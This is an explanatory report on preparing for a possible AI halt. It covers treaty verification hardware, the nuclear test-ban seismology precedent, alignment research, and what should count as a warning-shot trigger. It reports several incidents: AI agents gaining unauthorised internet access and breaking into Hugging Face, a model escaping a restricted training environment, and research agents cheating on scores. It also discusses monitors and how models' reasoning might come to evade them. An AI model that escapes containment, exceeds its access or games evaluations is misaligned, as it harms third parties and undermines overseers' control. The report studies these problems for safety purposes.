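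Cankaya also assumes that a cheating government wants to stay in the agreement and keep its cheating secret. Such a government has to avoid detection every time, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. This makes the engineering easier, because the system doesn't have to make every violation impossible. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating, and that depends on politics.

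A failed check would not prove cheating, because faulty hardware or a bug in the checking software could also produce a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would deter nobody. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches, with more disclosure at each stage, but leaves open what procedure would satisfy both. Diplomats and arms control veterans could work on such a procedure now, without new hardware.

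### What the models can do

Governments may also want to know whether a rival's model has passed a test for dangerous abilities. They would have to confirm that nobody altered the test and that the model tested was the one in use.

MIRI suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs approved code and hides the data from everyone else. Both countries would approve the test, and the chip would confirm that the model's weights matched those used in training or deployment. Simple versions may be available soon, although MIRI doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded government.

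The larger problem is that the tests themselves are poor, which better chips would not solve. MIRI judges that AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. Even a perfect verification system could therefore confirm that a model had passed a test that failed to detect the danger. For now, this is another reason to base agreements on computing power.

### How long the work would take

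Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that secret work too. Under those assumptions, they reached three main findings:

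- States could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Rules on developing and deploying AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.
- Detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields, above all weapons, face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement.
- Research and policy work done now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

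The report compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years. Over the same period, the report's rating for a system to detect emergencies in data centres rises from "no" to "maybe", and its rating for regulation of AI weapons rises from "very limited" to "limited". Early work makes the most difference for rules on data centres, and the agreements that Plan A and MIRI propose depend mainly on those rules.

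The time needed also depends on whether monitoring is built into AI chips or done by separate devices. New security features inside chips would take several years, because companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would have to design them, rivals would have to confirm that the chips had no secret functions, and the new chips would have to replace much of the existing stock. Separate devices, such as network taps, might take as little as several months of focused effort. Factories could make them with older technology, and rival countries could manufacture them together.

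Several months is best treated as the optimistic end of the range. Harack and colleagues themselves say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more cautious figure of one to two years. Cankaya's paper calls for deployment in "weeks or months, not years", but as a design requirement, not a forecast. The Oxford estimates also start from when governments get serious. The report's pessimism is about technology and secrecy, not political will, and it says that without political will AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

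If a crisis came next month, governments would have to use cruder tools, such as counting chips, installing cameras, protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. Harack and colleagues think states could set up checks on personnel comparatively quickly, but wouldn't want an agreement to rely on them alone. These tools are much better suited to verifying a complete shutdown of certain data centres than a rule that allows some computations and forbids others, because an idle data centre uses far less power than a busy one. A government without better verification might therefore have to choose between shutting down whole data centres and having no halt at all.

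### Prototypes, money and people

MIRI's work has moved from surveys towards components. The 2024 paper set out the options, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a short workshop paper that MIRI calls preliminary, listed technical measures that could support a halt. During 2026, the MIRI technical governance team published studies of trusted execution environments, limits on connections between chips, covert training across scattered sites, and ways to stop data leaking out of a monitored building. None of these is a finished system. Cankaya's overview gives a fair idea of how far the main parts have come:

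| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt | Proof that they work on the fastest links inside AI data centres, which the engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating |
| Devices that hash traffic at full speed | Research that mostly solves the problem | A commercial product, as far as Cankaya knows |
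| Filters that remove hidden signals from traffic | A working device from Rice University, built on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that would suit a treaty |
| Memory wiping | First experiments by Amodo Design | A fast, complete method that resists cheating |
| Sealed clusters for checking samples | A design built from known components | A full system that hostile experts have tried to break |

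The parts of verification that already have commercial customers are the most mature. This suggests that people doing readiness work could look for someone who will pay for verification before any treaty exists. Cankaya proposes selling it to customers who want proof that an AI provider ran the model they paid for. Such a product would get far more testing than a prototype built for a future treaty, though it would face weaker attackers.

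The equipment looks cheap compared with the data centres. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of tapping a data centre's links to the outside world is less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that Plan A's whole system would cost a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Nobody has built the system, so these figures could be badly wrong, but a government that feared a catastrophe could afford even ten times as much.

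Verification work is now short of people and early funding. In an account of the Berkeley workshop, which the Future of Life Institute initiated, Cankaya calls the field tiny and asks for chip engineers, cryptographers, diplomats and company founders. Some money is arriving, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology. According to the follow-up post to *Plan A*, work has begun on parts of a kit for converting data centres so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project also wants faster work on AI auditors that can inspect private data without revealing it.

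The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, calls a trusted verification system potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. A brief is still far from a pilot in a working data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest that a government could take a cheaper step alone by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less.

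Verification work goes out of date more slowly than a treaty's numerical limits. A MIRI post from December 2025 argued that the computation needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of 60 each year, rather than by the factor of three used in MIRI's draft agreement. If that is even roughly right, a fixed training limit would be out of date within months. A tap that records the machines' activity would still be useful, because governments could change the rules and the checking software without replacing it.

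### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists spent two decades developing a way to monitor a ban on nuclear tests before governments agreed to one.

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear explosions. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues had all become apparent by 1963. The hardest was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases, so instead of a complete ban, the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal.

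In March 1976 Sweden submitted papers proposing a group of experts to work on the problem. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group on 22 July, according to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025). *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) notes that there was "little or no political appetite" for a complete ban when the group began, and credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a ban alive.

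The group designed a worldwide network for sharing earthquake data and then tested it on a growing scale. In the first technical test, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged basic measurements, such as when a seismic wave reached a station. In 1987 the group agreed to a second test, in which countries would also exchange full recordings of the waves. The main part of that test took place in 1991. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists experts who had contributed national research. They came from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran. The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

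Much of the group's work carried over into the treaty's monitoring system, which combines a seismic network with sensors for radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the sea, and sends the results to an international data centre. NORSAR (1996), the Norwegian seismic research institute, judged seismic monitoring the most developed of these technologies, largely because of the group's work. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) records that Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all of its twenty years and then spent almost twenty more helping to set up the treaty's verification. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it, but its preparatory commission has built most of the network and runs it.

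The group's effect on the treaty is harder to establish. The treaty also included the three less developed technologies, so negotiators were evidently willing to adopt methods without twenty years of testing. But seismic monitoring mattered most for underground explosions, the issue negotiators had failed to resolve in 1963. Without the group, the later negotiators might have had to reopen that argument during talks that lasted less than three years. The group probably made the treaty easier to conclude, though the opportunity came from the end of the Cold War.

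The scientists also depended on governments from the start for an official mandate, data from national seismic stations, communication links and salaries for work with no deadline. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Dahlman (2013) draws on his time as the group's chairman to propose a similar international network for nuclear disarmament. His experience convinced him that technical preparation can come before political negotiation. But governments had appointed these experts, so they already knew and trusted the people whose work they adopted, an advantage that a nonprofit designing a way to monitor data centres does not have.

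AI verification lacks that official connection between rivals. Cankaya's workshop report describes China's AI treaty verification community as essentially nonexistent. Soviet and American seismologists tested a shared system together, but the Chinese government would see a system designed by American researchers alone as the other side's equipment. An official group of experts would cost very little and would not commit any government to a treaty, so it is one of the more realistic requests advocates could make today.

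The technical comparison is much less encouraging. Other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion on their own territory, but a training run sends no such signal abroad, so inspectors need equipment inside some of the most valuable and secretive buildings in the rival country. Few governments had strong reasons to hide earthquake data, which were also useful to ordinary science, whereas the records of an AI data centre contain what its owner most wants to protect. Forbidden training is also harder to identify than a nuclear explosion, because it may use the same chips and much of the same software as legal work.

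The seismologists could also wait from 1976 to 1996 without their work becoming obsolete, because the physics of earthquakes did not change. A method for monitoring AI data centres has to keep up with chips and training techniques that change every year, and few people who worry about advanced AI expect to have twenty years.

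## Alignment research intended for later adoption

AI companies are the usual adopters of technical alignment research, because they build the models that it helps train or monitor. Unlike a treaty, which needs governments, a new method can be in use at a company within weeks, without legislation or a deal with a rival. Technical methods are therefore the readiness work most likely to help if political will stays low, as in Plan C, in which the leading company alone pauses for a short time.

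The company still has to fit the method into its own training systems, pay for the extra computing power and check that the model hasn't become less useful. Outside researchers can rarely do this work because they can't train or inspect the company's best models. They usually have to show that a method works on small public models and hope that somebody at the company tries it on a large one.

An opening to adopt this research may come when a company's own model does something alarming or when a regulator makes a demand. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model. A slowdown may also free up time and people, as when Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects.

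### Known measures that cost too much

Some safety measures already work well enough to use, but companies apply them sparingly because they are expensive or slow research down. Monitoring at OpenAI is probably an example.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests when they gained unauthorised internet access and carried out the attack. At the time, OpenAI monitored its frontier models mainly in internal use and in its most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Four weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning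 and testing in which a model above a certain capability can use tools.

Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

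The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It doesn't mention the extra computing power as a reason, but an increase that large is an obvious reason to be selective. The announcement gives no figure for how much misbehaviour the system catches, and the monitoring did not end the misbehaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

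This is good evidence that a scare can quickly turn a known measure into a requirement. It is much weaker evidence that readiness work by outsiders helps, because OpenAI was expanding a system it already had. Outsiders could still help by making known measures cheaper. If monitoring added 2% to costs instead of 20%, a much smaller scare would be enough to make a company use it everywhere.

### Methods that need more work

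Other methods succeed in small experiments but aren't ready for a company's production system. One example comes from weak-to-strong supervision, which studies how people could train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate the problem with two models. A weak model acts as the teacher, and a stronger one learns from the teacher's flawed answers. They then measure how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

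performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a result of 1 means it has reached its full potential despite the poor teaching.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search for better methods. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small public models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own ideas and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks that the agents had not seen. But this method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

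Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too limited, since it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Still, a company that used this method in an emergency would have seen no measurable benefit. Before anyone could rely on it, researchers would have to find out why it failed, develop it on several models and kinds of task at once, and repeat the production trial. Outsiders can do much of this work, but only the company can run the production trial.

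### Agendas for a larger workforce

A research agenda can also be a product if it tells newcomers what to work on and how to know whether they have succeeded. The newcomers might be AI systems or engineers whom a company moves to safety work during a slowdown.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave such an agenda to AI systems. They chose ten well-studied failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure they assembled three to five tests. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed ways to train small public models and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

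share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if a method leaves even one test no better than before. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. An automated evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

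The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The same auditing tool provided the agent's target and the final score, so the comparison probably overstates how well the agent did.

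To rely on this process, a company would need tests for the failures it worries about, a broader check for damaged abilities, and evidence that the improvements survive further training, which Chen and colleagues did not examine. It would also have to watch the agents for cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

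### What lasts and what expires

The evidence on whether methods carry over to other models is mixed. The weak-to-strong method failed when Anthropic moved it from small models to a large one. The methods in Chen and colleagues' paper still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, some from a different developer. But a larger model from the same period is an easier test than a model built two years later in a new way.

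One technique from 2023, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, has lasted longer. The agents used it in 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy. It was still useful after three years of new models, though sycophancy was also the failure that the agents reduced least.

Monitoring methods are more likely to become outdated. Detectors that read a model's internal activity presumably need refitting for each new model. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning will be less useful if later models write down less of their reasoning or misrepresent it. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating agents, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal when it is trying to cheat, but it warned that future models' reasoning might not. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have already become harder to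 oversee.

Researchers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes a model's reasoning more informative to monitors. This training substantially improved models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had rewarded brevity. It also made the behaviour of models without this problem easier to predict on three benchmarks. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade a particular one. A company would probably have to repeat it for every new model, and would need to check each time that the model had not become better at choosing what to reveal.

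Test sets seem to last longer than methods. In 2025 Guan and colleagues released a set of tests for how well a monitor can predict a model's actions from its outputs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied them to a model that drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. The tests still worked, and the model was about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart. This is a slightly easy test of durability, because the model still produces its blocks in sequence. One of the datasets was uninformative because the model never misbehaved on it.

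Tests also become less useful as models get good enough to pass them easily, and they can lose their value once someone trains a model to pass them. Ten of the 39 cheating attempts involved training data that imitated the format of a test. Existing tests also don't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

A clear statement of the problem may be the research output that stays useful longest. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure of recovered performance for weak-to-strong supervision in 2023. Anthropic was able to use it unchanged in 2026, although its agents' best method did not transfer to one larger model.

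### Will AI systems redo the work?

Someone deciding whether to work for two years on an alignment method has to consider that AI systems may soon be able to produce a better one in a week. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to carry out research projects lasting months.

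The experiments on the ten failures support this argument. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to devise methods for seven of the failures, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per failure.

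A second comparison gives more reason to doubt the value of saving up ideas. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so a file of promising suggestions would have added little. However, every run began with a survey of published research. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. That was only one run, but it suggests that published human research still helped.

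The main reply comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, accept that AI agents can do well on tasks with a clear measure of success. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research includes at least two of these:

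- Deciding what to measure. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real danger.
- Combining the evidence. Ten studies may all suggest that a model is safe, but if they share a mistaken assumption they can all be wrong together.

The second problem can be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that each study alone would halve the odds that a model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten independent studies would cut the odds by a factor of about 1,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, together they may reduce the odds little more than one study would. AI agents that share the same training are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

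Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents that do research to be harder to catch than errors by human researchers. Companies train the agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some errors will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an error may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model.

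This argument is compatible with the results on the ten failures. Chen and colleagues chose those failures partly because objective tests existed, and they cite the warning about harder tasks. Anthropic also suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. AI may eventually help with evaluation too, but people would still need a way to check its evaluations.

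So automation weakens the case for developing methods by hand when good tests already exist, and strengthens the case for working on tests and on how to combine evidence. Some of that work can start now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI agents completed research projects whose results they have not seen, to find out how often the agents judge correctly. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them.

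There may not be much time for this work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems before AI agents do most of the research. The paper estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. That looks too long for extending existing monitoring. OpenAI announced such an extension within weeks, though it had already built the basic system.

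### Whether to wait for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather halt AI development, find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. On this view, most of today's methods will be useless because researchers can test them only on systems much weaker than the ones that matter, and those researchers could do more good by helping to bring about a halt. Even so, MIRI did not abandon technical research when it changed strategy in 2023.

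One objection is that a halt may never come. Amodei considers it "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, though he wants companies to slow down. If companies keep building more capable models, they will use whatever alignment methods exist, and researchers who waited for a halt will have contributed nothing. Supporters of Plan A add that a halt would deprive researchers of more capable models to experiment on.

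A short slowdown would also be much more useful to a field that had prepared for it. AI agents could run a well-designed experiment hundreds of times in six weeks, but people would probably need longer than that to agree on what the experiment should measure.

Waiting makes most sense for methods designed around today's models, particularly if the halt would last for decades. It makes much less sense for tests and standards of evidence, because governments would need them to decide when to lift the halt.

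## What event would count as the trigger

Governments would need a standard for starting a halt as well as for lifting one, but few plans that depend on a crisis specify which crisis. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development "before it is too late", a deadline that can't be dated. Plan A depends on "Mythos moments". *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post calling for more readiness work, expects pauses and mandatory oversight to become open to discussion after "a concrete incident". It quotes Dario Amodei as saying that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", but the quotation doesn't specify how much stronger. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht calls such hopes "frequently underspecified", which seems fair.

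A group can reasonably leave its trigger somewhat vague, because nobody can predict which disasters will move people, and a group that plans to campaign after only one kind of event will probably miss its chance. But the law or promise it campaigns for has to state exactly which events trigger it, or opponents can say after every incident that it doesn't qualify. A vague trigger also lets the group avoid ever asking whether its theory of change has failed.

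### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts:

- an event that outsiders can observe
- a threshold that separates it from lesser events
- a person or body that declares the threshold met
- a deadline for that decision
- the action that follows

The small nonprofit that wants a regulator to be able to stop dangerous training runs might draft this: "If a model breaks into at least three of the testing agency's ten practice networks without human help, the head of the agency must announce this within 14 days, and the developer must stop training the model until the agency approves its safeguards." A legislator could object to every number in that sentence, but they would have a specific proposal to negotiate.

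The closest existing equivalent to a trigger is the threshold in an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure once a stated threshold, usually a dangerous capability, is reached. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. In its main example, the threshold is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop users from getting such help, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't keep the model at all. Even people who think the danger will never come can support this promise alongside those who think it is imminent, because they expect it to require little more than some tests. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential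 Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is hard. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and basic equipment, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group did. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. They can have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI to find out which steps need the most help. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the promise taking effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

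OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has most of the five parts. It sets "Critical" thresholds for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The two pause plans describe the action in far more detail than the trigger.

| Part | OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
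|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Test results for a model | Leaders come to understand the danger | A series of alarming developments |
| Threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | None | None |
| Who declares it | OpenAI | Nobody named | The US president |
| Deadline | None given with the threshold | None | The late 2020s, in the scenario |
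| Action | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A worldwide halt, in fifteen articles | Joint regulation with China, beginning with a pause |

### When models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's trigger has already been tested in practice. On 6 August, the company concluded from a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed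 that Astra had reached the threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

So a promise written in advance quickly changed how a company acted. The buffer also worked, since OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure. But the break-in at Hugging Face had happened shortly before, and OpenAI gives both events as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell how much the promise alone achieved. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, declared the result and approved the remedy. The framework's halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a safeguard standard, so the company could largely decide for itself when to end it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

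Anthropic had more trouble deciding whether its models had reached a threshold at all. When it revised its if-then policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. However, it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and very few people are persuaded when it's unclear whether the threshold has been crossed.

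The revised policy drops Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one of the company's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since reaching one could bring huge costs or even a pause. The old promise also let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Karnofsky, one of the idea's developers, led the revision. His decision to give up the implied pause is fairly strong evidence that a company can't be relied on to declare a trigger that would stop its own business. An outside agency would have less reason to avoid declaring one, though it would depend on the company for access.

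*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers for a pause that people might have committed to in 2020, including AI that appears to deceive, AI that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and AI with "some degree of agentic capabilities". All of these have happened without a pause. The post concludes that people should honour the promises they would have made. One could equally conclude that these would have been bad triggers, since the third would cover an AI that can book a restaurant table.

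Getting leaders to agree on a trigger in advance may matter more than wording it precisely. One suggestion in the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is to approach politicians and military leaders and get them to agree that "something needed to be done" if a described event occurred. Even an informal agreement would make it more awkward for them to dismiss the event later.

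### High and low bars

People who disagree about whether warning shots will come often define the term differently. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* contrasts a narrow definition, which requires something as bad as mass death, with a broad one, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even an escape attempt that did no harm.

Some definitions of a warning shot depend on how much the event changes opinion. In an online discussion from about 2020, one participant counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the danger. Another replied that on this definition even COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for worse pandemics. Such a definition can't serve as a trigger, because nobody can apply it until people have reacted to the event.

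The published probabilities are old and rough, and they depend heavily on the bar:

- The participant who proposed the 50% test in about 2020 gave around a 5% chance to one dramatic version, in which an AI gambles on taking over, gets part of the way and fails. The person who raised COVID-19 expected plenty of smaller scares first, such as AI employees that embezzle money.
- A member of MIRI, writing in about 2022, set the bar at an event as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, with AI widely seen as the cause. The estimate was a 12% chance that this would ever happen, and only 6% that it would happen more than six years before AI either destroyed or saved the world.
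- The same person imagined a warning shot in 2023 and gave an 85% chance that it would make no major difference, 12% that it would make things a lot worse and 3% that it would make them a lot better.

The MIRI member described these numbers as very unreliable, and all of them predate the incidents of 2026. *Preparing for a warning shot* sets a much lower bar, "a non-existential public display of misalignment", and calls the probability non-trivial without giving a number. One reader later commented that the break-in at Hugging Face seemed to be such an event, though it was far smaller than a tenth of September 11. Whether the warning shot has already happened or was never likely therefore depends on the definition.

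### MIRI's criteria, applied to a blackout

In August 2026, MIRI's technical governance team published a framework with eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will occur and lead to effective action. The team grades each type of event as pass, uncertain or fail on the first seven criteria. It doesn't grade the eighth, the availability of a response, because that depends little on the event.

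Suppose that next January a criminal gang uses an AI agent to extort money from an American power company. The agent goes further than the gang intended and cuts off electricity to three million people for four days. About 200 of them die of cold. Investigators confirm the agent's role seven weeks later. The grades below are illustrative.

| Criterion | What it requires | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
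| Likely | The event is plausible on present knowledge | Pass: hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed |
| Timely | It comes early enough for a response to prevent the worst | Uncertain: that depends on how close dangerous AI is by then |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass: people freeze in their homes |
| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly enough for society to experience a single moment | Pass: four days |
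| Unexpected | People see something they had not thought plausible, so they re-examine their beliefs | Uncertain: experts have predicted such attacks for years, but not an agent that exceeds its criminal instructions |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Fail for seven weeks, then uncertain |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development instead of demanding more of it | Probably fail: power companies ask for AI to defend the grid |
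| Response availability | A legitimate, well-formed policy has well-placed advocates, and easier policies have already failed | Fail for a halt: Congress has not yet tried the easier option of stricter grid security |

The blackout has the qualities that make an event dramatic but is weakest on those that determine how people respond. Roughly the same is true of the team's real examples. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be even harder, because the company might have deleted the conversations or the culprit might have spread the work over several accounts and models. Many people would also want more AI to help develop vaccines. Military AI has the further problem of arriving gradually. Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026,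 and generals who see this will probably order similar machines.

The amount of harm an event does is a poor guide to how viscerally people will react to it. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The cyberattacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine were more technically sophisticated and did real damage, but they left little lasting impression on people outside the security field.

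The criteria can conflict. An event that specialists consider likely may surprise them less, so a good warning shot has to be one that the people preparing for it consider likely but that surprises everyone else. More visceral events may tend to come later, when AI is more capable and there is less time to respond. The framework also counts an event as attributed to AI if people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did. A group that used a false belief to win a halt could lose both the halt and its reputation when the truth came out.

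The team concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. That follows if only a halt would be adequate, as MIRI believes. The backlash criterion would be wrong for most other products. An organisation with a bill on grid security would want the same reaction to the blackout that MIRI would count as a failure. The same is partly true of chip tracking, which a government might adopt just to find out who was running the agent. The team also accepts that many smaller steps, instead of a single shock, could lead to effective governance, but doubts that there is time for them.

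### Reasons to expect silence or confusion

Leicht's argument is less tied to any one policy. If the safeguards that AI companies put on their models work fairly well, amateurs won't manage to cause small disasters, and the first visible harm may come from a determined group that found a way around the safeguards. Such a group would probably do a lot of damage, so with good safeguards there could be no mild warning before a terrible disaster.

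Leicht also doubts that near-misses count, even when a catastrophe is prevented. An example is a supplier who grows suspicious and refuses to ship a pathogen to an AI agent. Unemployment might never produce a triggering event either, if firms hire slightly fewer people each year until the effect is enormous.

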